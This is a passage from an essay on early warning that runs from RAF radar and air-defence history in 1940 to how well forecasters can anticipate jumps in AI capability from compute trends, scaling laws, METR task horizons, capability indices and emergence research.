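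The share at readiness is easier to check. According to the Air Ministry's pamphlet, one part of the force was usually kept at readiness and two parts at slower states of preparation. If the parts were equal, a third of the fighters would be ready, slightly fewer than the example assumes. But when the ready squadrons took off, controllers brought the others forward to meet a second or third attack. A patrolling force has no such reserve, so counting a single raid understates the gain from early warning. However, controllers had to hold some fighters back for the next wave, so 120 fighters against a single raid is a rather generous estimate.

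Early warning also saves flying hours. Patrols in the example use 1,800 hours a day whether or not anyone attacks. If a sortie against a detected raid lasts an hour and a quarter, 120 fighters use 150 hours, so the RAF could meet twelve such raids with the hours needed for one day's patrols. On a quiet day it would save almost all 1,800 hours. The saving depends on how often the enemy attacks, so no single multiplier can express it.

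### Did more fighters in contact mean more effect?

The calculation so far covers only how many fighters find the raid. Five times as many fighters in contact might do five times the damage, or more, or less. During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed two simple laws of combat that give different answers.

The square law, as the Dupuy Institute (2018), an American research group that studies past battles, describes it, applies when each side knows where its opponents are and can turn to a new target after each kill. A side's losses then depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. If *B* British aircraft fight *G* German ones, and *b* and *g* are the rates at which a single aircraft on each side scores kills, then

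d*B*/d*t* = −*gG* and d*G*/d*t* = −*bB*.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *bB*² − *gG*² stays constant throughout the fight. A force's fighting strength therefore grows with the square of its numbers. If 200 aircraft meet 100 of equal quality and both sides fight to the end, the larger force wins with √(200² − 100²), or about 173, aircraft left, a loss of about 27.

The linear law applies when each side knows only roughly where the other is. The chance that a shot hits something then also depends on the number of targets, so each side loses aircraft at a rate proportional to *B* × *G*. The quantity *bB* − *gG* stays constant, and the force of 200 loses 100 aircraft in destroying its opponent. A series of single duels gives the same result.

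If radar warning puts five times as many fighters into a battle, the defenders become five times as strong under the linear law and twenty-five times as strong under the square law. The square law also supports Leigh-Mallory's case for massed wings, while the linear law gives little reason to delay an attack while a wing forms.

Testing the laws requires daily figures from both sides, which few air campaigns have. The Battle of Britain is the exception, according to the Dupuy Institute's *The Battle of Britain Data Base* (2019). Researchers can use pilots' combat records, quartermasters' reports of lost aircraft and intercepted German radio messages.

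Johnson and MacKay (2011), in *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain*, fitted generalised versions of the equations to daily sorties and losses from 14 August to 30 October 1940 to estimate how strongly losses depended on each side's numbers. In their best fit, neither side's losses depended on the number of British sorties. British losses rose as *G* to the power 1.2 and German losses as *G* to the power 0.9, where *G* is now the number of German sorties.

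British losses grew with the number of German aircraft in the air, roughly as the square law predicts. German losses also followed the number of German aircraft, as if each German sortie carried a nearly fixed risk, whereas the square law makes them depend on the number of British fighters. When the Germans doubled their sorties, British losses rose by a factor of about 2.3 and German losses by about 1.9, so busy days favoured the Luftwaffe. The ratio of losses did not depend significantly on the ratio of forces.

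Taken literally, the fit implies that the RAF could have sent up twice as many fighters on a given day without shooting down any more German aircraft. That can't hold all the way down to zero British fighters, when only accidents and anti-aircraft fire would have caused German losses. The data come only from days when radar was working and the RAF sent up substantial forces, usually larger ones when more Germans came, so the effects of the two sides' numbers are hard to separate. Daily totals also combine many separate fights and include sorties that met no enemy. Losses per sortie fell sharply after 15 September, and the equations fitted that later period less well. The fit is good evidence that adding more fighters to the battle brought diminishing returns, but it doesn't show how the RAF would have done with only the handful of fighters that patrols could have put in the right place.

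Other air campaigns show the same pattern. In an article for *Air Power Review*, Horwood, MacKay and Price compared several campaigns and found that none followed a square law in combat. Instead, the fighting was consistently lopsided between attack and defence. They argue that air forces have focused too much on attacking and on massing aircraft, and have missed this difference. On their account, the defenders in 1940 gained sorties that found targets without being targeted themselves.

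A bomber has to fly in formation over enemy territory to a particular place, and it is a target for the whole trip. A fighter waiting on an airfield is not a target for German fighters. Once it takes off, a controller can try to direct it to attack the bombers from above, at a moment that suits the defenders, and it can break away when its ammunition runs out. A fighter on patrol spends most of its time in the air with no bombers to shoot at, and any German fighter that finds it can attack. With warning, British fighters therefore spent fewer hours exposed and could do damage in a larger share of them. Squadrons lost part of this advantage while they gathered into wings.

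If that is right, the first squadron to find a raid mattered more than the fifth, and early warning helped mainly by ensuring that at least one squadron met nearly every daylight raid. Park's habit of sending squadrons in singly or in pairs made good use of the warning, although under a square law it would have wasted his numbers. A squadron could also affect a raid without shooting down any bombers, and loss counts don't measure that effect. On 15 September, for example, the first attackers ran the German escorts low on fuel.

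### What a replay of the battle can measure

The most direct way to measure the gain would be to rerun the battle without Chain Home. *Bootstrapping the Battle of Britain* (Fagan, Horwood and colleagues, 2020) uses a statistical method that comes close to replaying the campaign. It treats each day's fighting as a draw from a pool of possible days, and builds thousands of alternative campaigns by drawing days at random from the real record. The same day can appear several times in one campaign and not at all in another. After setting a threshold for victory, one can count how many of these campaigns each side wins.

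Fagan and colleagues model counterfactuals by changing how often particular days are drawn. Suppose one side in a hundred-day campaign improved its tactics after day 70, and a historian wants to know what would have happened if it had done so after day 40. The historian draws each of the first seventy days less often and each of the last thirty more often, so that an average replay contains forty days of the old tactics and sixty of the new. The threshold for victory is partly a matter of judgement, so they start from a historian's belief about how close the real battle was and work back to the threshold that matches it. They place more weight on how the odds of victory change between scenarios than on the odds themselves.

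In the replays, German air superiority was more likely if the Luftwaffe had concentrated more heavily on airfields, and much more likely if it had begun its campaign earlier. Neither scenario removes radar, and the method could not easily do so, because Chain Home was operating on every day in the record and reshuffling those days cannot produce a summer without it. The nearest substitute would be the days when bombing had put stations out of action, but those days were few and the rest of the chain was still working. Any estimate of the gain from warning therefore still rests on assumptions, as it does in the illustrative day.

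### Something to multiply

The formula for availability does not depend on the size of the force. With 60 fighters instead of 600, warning would still multiply the number available to meet a raid by five, but only from two or three to twelve, which would do little against a formation of several hundred aircraft. According to the Air Ministry's pamphlet, the high interception rate allowed Britain's advantage in pilots and aircraft to have its full effect.

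The RAF acquired its force only just in time. It thought it needed fifty squadrons of Hurricanes and Spitfires against 2,000 German bombers. It had planned to have them by March 1942, and it barely reached that number in July 1940. Factories delivered 141 fighters in February 1940, against a plan of 171, and 446 in June. If the Luftwaffe had attacked in strength a few months earlier, the radar chain would have detected the raids just as well, but the RAF would have had fewer fighters to send.

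Numbers alone were not enough either, because the fighters had to find and attack the enemy, and at night in 1940 they mostly could not. The coastal stations detected bombers both by day and at night, and some of the RAF's night fighters carried small radar sets. But a controller had to guide the pilot very close to the bomber before the fighter's set was useful, and the coastal chain was too imprecise for that and covered only the sea. According to Hanbury Brown's article on Radar Pages, the defences destroyed less than half of one per cent of the bombers that came at night in September and October, and guns accounted for nearly all of those losses.

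A fivefold gain in available fighters achieves almost nothing when the interception rate is close to zero. In October 1940 the RAF received its first radar designed to guide fighters over land, and controllers and crews then spent several months learning to work together. In May 1941 night fighters with airborne radar shot down about 100 bombers, while the guns shot down 30.

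## Why were minutes enough in 1940, and why did warning fail elsewhere?

In autumn 1940, British radar stations detected night bombers about as far out as they had detected day bombers that summer. Fighters intercepted most of the day raids but almost none of the night raids, so warning time alone cannot explain the difference.

The warning time has to exceed the time needed to report the threat, decide and act. The people who receive the report must also believe it and have a response that works. If they don't believe it or have no working response, an extra ten minutes of warning makes no difference.

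By day in 1940 the RAF met all these conditions for London, with about seventeen minutes to spare according to the time budget given earlier. At Dover its fighters would have been about three minutes too late. Ships off the coast were even harder to protect because they sailed mostly along the edge of the defended area, as Douglas (1948) explains in *Air Operations by Fighter Command*, his despatch on the year after he succeeded Dowding. The RAF could seldom be sure of protecting them without standing patrols or squadrons held at high readiness near the shore. Douglas considered patrols extravagant and inefficient, but the navy kept asking for them, and he accepted that they were sometimes the only option.

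### Six years of preparation

The RAF could use a few minutes' warning because it had already used several years' warning to build its defences. German rearmament gave Britain *strategic warning*, which is notice, months or years ahead, that a kind of threat is coming, in time to build a defence. Chain Home gave *tactical warning* of each raid, which is notice that a particular event is under way, in time to use a defence that already exists.

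Britain's response began just under six years before the battle, when ministers approved a plan on 31 July 1934 for 75 squadrons to defend the country. The following spring Hitler told the British Foreign Secretary that Germany had already matched Britain in the air, and the government tried to speed up the expansion. Ministers had felt much less urgency in the 1920s. According to the Air Ministry's history of operational research, a committee reported in 1928 that listening for engines was the only way to detect aircraft that had any hope of success, and its work stopped that November.

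Radar was cheap at first. The Treasury allowed £12,300 for the first year, and in May 1935 three scientific officers and six assistants began work at a disused airfield at Orfordness in Suffolk. By the end of July they could detect an aircraft 39 miles away. In December the Air Ministry ordered five stations for £60,000. In November 1937 it ordered 20 production sets for £380,000, or £19,000 each.

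The work also ran late. The Air Ministry wanted the five stations working by August 1936. Bawdsey Radar's *A world first* gives 24 September 1937 as the date Bawdsey became the world's first fully operational radar station, and the five stations were not all in continuous use until September 1938. The two-year delay did little harm because war was still a year away. If the programme had started two years later and run at the same pace, its first five stations would have entered service in September 1940, when the Luftwaffe was already bombing London.

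Those stations went into continuous use during the Munich crisis, which ended when Britain and France agreed to let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. In Campbell's account, staff began moving the filter room from Bawdsey to Bentley Priory the day before the agreement, and it took control there about six weeks later, on 8 November. Within a week of the agreement, Sholto Douglas held a meeting that set 1 April 1939 as the date for finishing the radar chain. By the outbreak of war in September 1939, the chain had grown from five stations to about twenty, and the RAF had begun to expand faster than the Luftwaffe. Germany used the year too, so it is debatable whether the delay helped Britain overall, but it clearly helped the air defences.

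Watson-Watt's choice of equipment also saved time. He built Chain Home largely from commercial radio technology and accepted a "third-best" design, reasoning that the second-best would come too late and the best would never come. Germany's early-warning radar, Freya, was smaller, more precise and easier to point, but it was more complicated to make, and only eight stations were working when the war began. In March 1940 Dowding still called radar "very capricious and unreliable, but it is better than nothing".

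By the summer of 1940 the stations had improved, and commanders had very little left to decide when a raid appeared. A plot reached the group and sector tables about ninety seconds after an operator saw the echo. Beside the map, the group commander had a board showing which squadrons were ready, and his order could be a single sentence naming a squadron and a numbered raid. He didn't have to consult Dowding, let alone a minister. He also had good reason to trust the map. Controllers had practised with it in a large exercise in August 1939, and Dowding reported afterwards that they intercepted daylight raids "with ease and regularity". If a commander sent up a squadron unnecessarily, he wasted about an hour of flying.

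### Reports that did not reach the fighters

Radar's first air exercise went badly. Dowding sat at Bawdsey watching the screens for a formation of bombers and heard them pass overhead before anyone had directed a fighter towards them. Many accounts date this to 1937 and blame the reporting, because pilots received too many messages, some of them contradictory. A first-hand account on Radar Pages puts the exercise in September 1936, which fits the state of the equipment better, since Bawdsey was not fully operational for another year. In another version, the radar failed to detect the bombers until they were very close. Detection and reporting may both have failed, but only the reporting problem needed a new kind of organisation. In 1937 Watson-Watt set up a group to work on it, which developed the filter room with the RAF.

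The German air force had no such organisation in December 1939, when 22 British Wellington bombers flew across the Heligoland Bight, off Germany's North Sea coast, to attack warships at Wilhelmshaven. Freya radar operators detected them about 70 miles away, or 21 minutes' flight at 200 miles an hour. Accounts differ about what happened to the information. In one, the operators guided fighters to the bombers by radio, but the fighters arrived only after the bombers had attacked the ships. In another, the air force's radar crew could not speak to the fighters, and the only radar report to get through came from a naval set near the target, too late to help.

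More than 100 German aircraft took off, and fewer than half of them found the bombers. The RAF had achieved a similar rate in exercises before the war and claimed a far higher one for 1940. The Germans still destroyed about half the Wellingtons, because the sky was clear and the bombers had a long way to fly home without an escort. A late response can therefore be useful, at least when the aim is to destroy bombers rather than to protect the target. The result also encouraged the Luftwaffe to buy more radar, the part of its system that already worked. By the spring of 1940 it had installed eleven Freya radar stations along Germany's western border, but it had not yet built a network like Britain's to connect them to fighters.

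### Believing the wrong report and dismissing the right one

On 6 September 1939, three days into the war, the British system responded quickly to a raid that did not exist. After an early-morning report of unidentified aircraft near the Essex coast, controllers sent up Hurricanes to investigate. The usual explanation is that a fault at a Chain Home station left its operators unable to tell aircraft in front of the station from aircraft behind it, so the Hurricanes climbing inland appeared on the screen as more raiders coming in from the sea. Controllers sent up more fighters, which made the raid look bigger. Spitfire pilots mistook two of the Hurricanes for Messerschmitts and shot them down, killing one of the Hurricane pilots, Montague Hulton-Harrop.

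The RAF calls this the Battle of Barking Creek. Identification failed, and the speed of the rest of the system made the failure worse because each response produced fresh evidence of an attack. Delegating the authority to launch saves time when the report is right, but it also removes a chance to ask whether the raid is real. The RAF kept the delegation and worked on identification.

At Pearl Harbor, the US Army had a radar warning but did not act on it. Just after seven on the morning of 7 December 1941, two privates at Opana, a radar station on the north coast of the Hawaiian island of Oahu, saw an exceptionally large echo more than 130 miles out. It came from the Japanese aircraft that would begin bombing the fleet a little before eight. The privates telephoned the army's information centre, where most of the plotters had gone to breakfast, and at about 7.20 spoke to Lieutenant Kermit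 Tyler, who was new to the work. They did not tell him how large the echo was. Tyler knew that a flight of American B-17 bombers was due that morning, so he concluded that the radar had found them and told the privates not to worry.

Even if Tyler had believed the report, the defenders might not have had time to use it fully. Only about thirty-five minutes remained after the call, and the army's fighters on Oahu were officially at four hours' notice, compared with five minutes for an RAF squadron at readiness. Some pilots got into the air during the attack, so the official figure overstates how long they needed. Thirty-five minutes was also enough time to man some anti-aircraft guns and start spreading out the parked aircraft, which commanders had lined up close together to protect them from sabotage. Acting on the warning would probably have reduced the losses but not prevented the attack.

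Tyler's guess was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. Suppose a warning system raises the alarm on 99 per cent of days when an attack comes and, wrongly, on 1 per cent of days when none does. If attacks come on half of all days, 99 alarms in 100 are real. If an attack comes on one day in a thousand, a thousand days produce about one real alarm and ten false ones, so only about 9 per cent of alarms are real. Even with identical equipment, a controller in Kent in August 1940 could reasonably have trusted an alarm far more than a lieutenant in Hawaii in peacetime. People who receive warnings about new AI capabilities are likely to be closer to Tyler's position, because the events they are warned about are rare or have never happened.

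But a 9 per cent chance can be enough to act on. Acting makes sense when the loss it would prevent, multiplied by the chance that the alarm is real, exceeds the burden of responding. Calling gun crews to their posts on a Sunday morning would have been almost no burden compared with the loss of several battleships. Tyler could have thought that the aircraft were probably American and still raised the alarm. To do so, he would have needed an easy, agreed response to an uncertain report, like the private caution that British headquarters sent to police and fire stations before it sounded the sirens.

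### Night raids that the RAF could see but not stop

The RAF had years of strategic warning that bombers would come at night. According to Campbell, Watson-Watt predicted in February 1936 that successful radar would drive an enemy to attack in darkness or through cloud. Tizard made the same point in a letter to Dowding that April, more than four years before the Blitz, the German night bombing campaign, began in earnest.

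The plots that guided pilots were too imprecise for night interception because they could be wrong by five miles. A pilot could usually spot a bomber within that distance by day and fly to it, but tests showed that at night he could see another aircraft only at about 1,000 feet, or perhaps 2,000 in the best moonlight. At 1,000 feet, he had to get roughly twenty-six times closer than he did by day.

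Covering that gap required a radar set in the fighter and a more precise radar on the ground. A small team began work on the airborne set in August 1936 but spent much of the next two years on a version for finding ships. When the war began, the Air Ministry diverted the researchers to fitting unfinished sets into aircraft. Arthur Tedder, the ministry's director general of research, admitted in January 1940 that it had been a "fatal mistake" to rush the set into production before it was ready. Planners had hoped that ordinary day fighters could intercept bombers at night with the help of searchlights. According to Douglas's despatch, this failed because the searchlights, which relied on sound to find their targets, were ineffective against bombers above about 12,000 feet, and because cloud or moonlight often hid the beams from the pilots.

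The airborne radar set could not detect a bomber further away than the fighter's own height above the ground, because echoes from the ground swamped anything beyond that distance. Its maximum range at any height was three and a half miles. A controller on the ground therefore had to guide the fighter to within about three miles of the bomber, at roughly the right altitude. In the first half of October 1940, radar-equipped Blenheim fighters from Kenley, south of London, made 92 flights and 28 radar interceptions but shot down nothing. The Blenheim was often too slow to catch a bomber that its crew had found.

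On the night of 14 November, nearly 500 German aircraft bombed Coventry for more than nine hours. Douglas maintained that the defences were "not unprepared". The RAF flew 123 fighter sorties, a few of which led to inconclusive combat, and anti-aircraft gunners claimed two bombers. The raid killed 380 people by Douglas's count and an estimated 554 by Campbell's. Three weeks later Douglas, by then in command, reported that pilots had sighted 31 enemy aircraft in nearly 500 night sorties, so at most about 6 per cent of sorties led to a sighting.

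The RAF tried many other responses in the meantime, including releasing balloons with explosive charges into the bombers' path. On the first attempt, on 27 December, poor communications delayed the first balloons until thirty-five minutes after the order, and the attack soon died away. The second attempt, in January, went to plan, with crews releasing 1,252 balloons in three hours, but about 60 bombers flew through them, apparently unharmed. Jamming was much more useful. A unit called No. 80 Wing interfered with the radio beams that German crews used for navigation and drew many of them away from their targets. Douglas thought that until March 1941 these countermeasures did as much as any other part of the defence to reduce the effect of the raids.

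The missing ground radar arrived in early 1941. Its screen showed the bomber and the fighter together, so one controller could steer the pilot without waiting for plots to pass through several rooms. Watson-Watt estimated that it made a fighter with airborne radar about five times as effective at getting into combat. In March the defences claimed 43 night bombers, 22 of them by fighters. On 10 May they claimed 28 out of more than 500 sorties, roughly 5 per cent, up from about half of one per cent the previous autumn.

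That night was an unusual test of the new equipment. The sky was clear, and single-engined fighters without radar made 19 of the claims, most of them probably while patrolling over London, where the bombers were bound to come. The heavy raids ended the following night, mainly because Germany was moving its bombers east to attack the Soviet Union. Strategic warning of night bombing had been early and accurate, but an effective response reached full strength only as the campaign ended.

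### Attackers too fast for the defence

The V-2, which Germany first fired at London in September 1944, left no time to send up fighters. It could fly about 200 miles in about five minutes, and an RAF squadron at readiness took five minutes just to leave the ground. The rocket arrived faster than sound, so people heard its approach only after it had exploded. Even with more warning, no fighter or gun could have stopped a V-2 in flight.

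Chain Home could still detect the rockets. The RAF reorganised several stations to watch for launches, and plotters used the reported ranges to work out each rocket's path and the area it might hit. But with two or three minutes' warning at best, most people could only have taken cover. The RAF also sent fighters to look for the launchers, but the crews moved them by road and camouflaged them well. Spitfire pilots once shot at a V-2 as it rose from a wood, with no known result.

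Jet bombers posed a less extreme version of the same problem. After the war, British planners estimated that an interception took about 23 minutes from first detection. Radar therefore had to detect an attacker at least as far away as it could fly in 23 minutes. The next table shows these distances, assuming that the attacker flies straight towards the radar station and the defenders want to meet it there.

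| Attacker | Speed in miles an hour | Detection distance needed, in miles |
|---|---|---|
| Dornier 17 on 15 September 1940 | 180 | 69 |
| Faster bomber of 1940 | 240 | 92 |
| Jet bomber | 625 | 240 |
| V-2, averaged over its flight | 2,400 | 920 |

Chain Home's range of 80 to 100 miles was about right for the first two. Even after improvements, it could barely reach 240 miles in the best conditions. The RAF had strategic warning of this problem as well, since the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and had aircraft that could carry one to Britain. It ordered a new long-range radar to be ready by 1957, and the first sets entered service in 1954. Longer range could restore the old margin against jets, but it would have gained the defenders little against the V-2, which they still had no way to shoot down.

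### Would more information have helped?

Scholars of intelligence have argued over cases like Pearl Harbor for more than sixty years, often about whether better collection of information would have prevented them. The American historian Roberta Wohlstetter framed the debate in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She called evidence of a particular danger a *signal*, and the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it *noise*. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941, and on 27 November Washington warned commanders in the Pacific that war might be close. But other evidence pointed to an attack on South-East Asia or the Soviet Union, and the army in Hawaii was expecting sabotage. The signals were hard to distinguish from the noise until after the attack.

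On this view, collecting more information brings in more noise along with the signals and may leave analysts no better off. Wohlstetter did not think any source, even a broken code, could provide certainty about an enemy's intentions, and she concluded that "our plans must work without it."

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that in the best-known intelligence failures, the people who gathered the information seldom made the crucial mistakes. Analysts sometimes did, but most often it was the leaders who received their work. His book *Surprise Attack* (1982) argues that sudden attacks tend to succeed despite some warning because leaders delay acting on it. They may have good reasons to delay. In May 1973 Israel took costly steps towards mobilisation when Egypt seemed to be preparing for war, and no attack came. When similar signs appeared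 that October, Israeli leaders hesitated until a few hours before Egypt and Syria attacked. A more sensitive warning system would have missed fewer attacks but raised more false alarms, which make people more likely to wait. Betts concluded that some failures are inevitable and that reforms often replace one kind of error with another.

Cynthia Grabo was more hopeful. She spent decades as a warning analyst for the US government and in the early 1970s wrote *Anticipating Surprise*, a handbook for her colleagues that was not released to the public until 2002. A country preparing a major attack has to move troops, call up reserves and build up supplies. Analysts can list such steps beforehand and watch for them, even if they can't predict the exact day. She thought warning efforts usually lacked exhaustive research by people with enough time and background knowledge to see how scattered details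 fitted together. She also insisted that alarming facts become a warning only when somebody turns them into a judgement and gets it across to a person who can act.

Grabo, Wohlstetter and Betts all doubted that gathering more intelligence would solve the problem alone, but they disagreed about how much it could help. In Grabo's method, collectors look for the steps on the list, and an extra detail may complete the picture. Wohlstetter would expect the same detal to arrive with a dozen misleading ones. Betts thought even a clearer picture might change little if leaders found it too expensive to act.

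Ariel Levite challenged the premise in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987), arguing that the Americans had no strong evidence before Pearl Harbor that Japan would attack Hawaii. Six months later, codebreakers learned that the Japanese fleet was heading for Midway, another Pacific island, and roughly when it would arrive. The navy believed them, positioned its carriers and won. This suggests that specific enough information can overcome noise and hesitation. But better information was not the only change, because Midway came during the war, when commanders already expected attacks and had forces ready to meet them.

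How much better detection helps depends on which step in the chain is weakest. Suppose defenders must detect an attack, report it, believe the report, decide in time and respond effectively, and that each step independently succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The whole sequence then succeeds about 59 per cent of the time, and perfect detection would raise that to 66 per cent. If the response works only 10 per cent of the time, the sequence succeeds 6.6 per cent of the time, and perfect detection would raise that only to 7.3 per cent. Real steps are not independent, since a clearer signal is easier to believe and quicker to act on, so better detection can help more than this calculation suggests. Precise ground radar greatly improved night fighting in 1941, once crews had faster fighters with their own radar. A second radar at Opana might have convinced Tyler, but it would not have put the army's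 fighters at five minutes' notice.

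## Can a jump in AI capability be seen before it arrives?

Chain Home's operators saw aircraft that had already taken off. The nearest equivalent in AI is testing a new model before its release, when the capability exists but few people can use it. Any earlier warning has to be a forecast. Forecasters can work from developers' plans for computing power, from the regular way models improve as they get larger, from trends in test results, from smaller models or from expert judgement. The methods that give the longest notice usually produce the vaguest forecasts.

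### Computing power and scaling laws

A developer has to order chips, secure electricity and put up buildings, often a year or more before it can train a much larger model, and construction on that scale is hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing four- or fivefold a year. Anyone who knows a developer's building plans can therefore estimate a year or two ahead how large its models could be. It is harder to estimate how capable they will be, because a better training method can get the same result from much less computing power, and outsiders seldom hear of one in advance.

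*Scaling laws* go a step further by relating the size of a training run to its *loss*. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, and the loss measures how poor those predictions are. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a simple formula to the results:

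*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens in its training text. *E* is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became. The published constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these constants, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens should have a loss of about 1.94. Multiplying both *N* and *D* by ten takes about a hundred times the computing power and lowers the loss to about 1.81.

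Loss is predictable because it averages over a huge number of guesses about every kind of text, so a sudden gain in one skill barely changes it. For the same reason, it is a poor measure of any one skill. A fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 means the probability a model typically gives the correct next token rises from about 14 to 16 per cent. The formula can't be used to convert that into the chance that the model can write a working cyberattack.

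### Trends in task length

Forecasters can also extrapolate test results directly, without using the loss. The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's *50 per cent time horizon* as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The model usually works several times faster than the expert.

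METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the model six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *b* sets how steep the curve is and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50 per cent. Suppose that *h* is 12 hours and *b* is two-thirds. The model then has an 80 per cent chance on tasks of an hour and a half and a 20 per cent chance on tasks of 96 hours.

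Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year. If some danger began with tasks ten times longer than a working week, there would be twelve months' notice at the newer rate, compared with about twenty-three at the older one.

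METR needed the longer tasks because it can't find the point where a model fails half the time without tasks that the model fails. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, of which 31 took people eight hours or more. Only five took 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had just scored "at least 16 hours", with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The choice of analysis also mattered more near the suite's upper limit. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that spring, its estimates of some recent models' horizons fell by as much as 20 per cent.

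The trend is more robust than the individual measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every case, but a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would shift the estimated date of reaching a given horizon by a little over four months.

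Equal percentage increases in time horizon also may not reflect equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one could therefore take much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some apparent jumps may come from how ability is measured.

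A bigger uncertainty is how well success on METR's tasks predicts success at other work. The tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check most of the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the November update METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Critics objected that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would make the gap look larger than it is, but that seems unlikely to explain most of a 33-fold difference.

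How much this weakens the warning depends on the danger. An attempt to break into a computer network either works or fails, much like METR's tasks, so the trend is probably a better guide to hacking than to work that needs judgement, such as choosing a line of research.

### Epoch's capability index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method assumes that scores on a benchmark rise along an S-shaped curve as models become more capable. It fits all the results together to estimate each model's capability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' results link those benchmarks. When models reach top scores on one benchmark, harder ones can measure further progress.

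Epoch arbitrarily fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. According to Globaia, the best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, so the best score rose about 12 points a year until then and 20 points over the next year. Epoch refits the scale as new results arrive, so those rates could be off by a few points.

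A change in the index's trend becomes visible only slowly. Epoch AI found that progress sped up by about 90 per cent in April 2024, roughly when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. METR's horizon showed a 40 per cent acceleration in October 2024. Epoch's analysis used data up to November 2025, nineteen months after the change it identified. A few strong results in a row can be luck, so confirming a new trend takes results from many more models.

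Even then, the two measures may share a bias, because both rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns in a separate analysis that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried the two models at the top of the index on Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

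### Smaller models and the dispute over emergence

Extrapolation fails if an ability appears suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) describes tasks on which models did no better than chance until they passed a certain size, when scores rose sharply. The paper calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

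Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. Suppose a task takes fifty steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes the task in 0.5 per cent of attempts. At 95 per cent per step it finishes 8 per cent, and at 99 per cent it finishes 61 per cent. The model's skill improves steadily, but a test that gives credit only for finished tasks shows almost no progress and then a jump. In one large collection of benchmarks, Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92 per cent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods.

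An attacker needs all fifty steps to work, so the jump in successful attacks is real whatever causes it. Evaluators who score each step separately could foresee the jump if they know beforehand which steps matter.

Developers already use small models to predict large ones. According to OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), researchers predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power, and its pass rate on a set of coding problems from runs that used at most a thousandth. On another task, accuracy had fallen as models grew but recovered with GPT-4, so extending the trend would have wrongly predicted a further fall.

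*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) describes a way to predict when an ability will appear. Extra training on one task makes the ability appear in smaller models than usual, and the size of that shift helps to predict how large a model must be to show it without the extra training. In tests, this worked for models trained with up to four times more computing power. The computing power used in training runs grows four- or fivefold a year, so the method gives a little under a year's notice, and only for abilities that someone has thought to test.

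Later work has been less encouraging about prediction in general. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed earlier results and found that performance on particular tasks scaled predictably in only 39 per cent of cases. Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained small models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks the runs fell into two groups, one that learned the skill and one that did not, and larger models learned it more often. The average over many runs would therefore rise smoothly with model size, while the result of a single run could jump. A developer trains very few models at the largest scale, so it may not find out whether a run will learn the skill until that run is well advanced.

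### A test case: FrontierMath Tier 4

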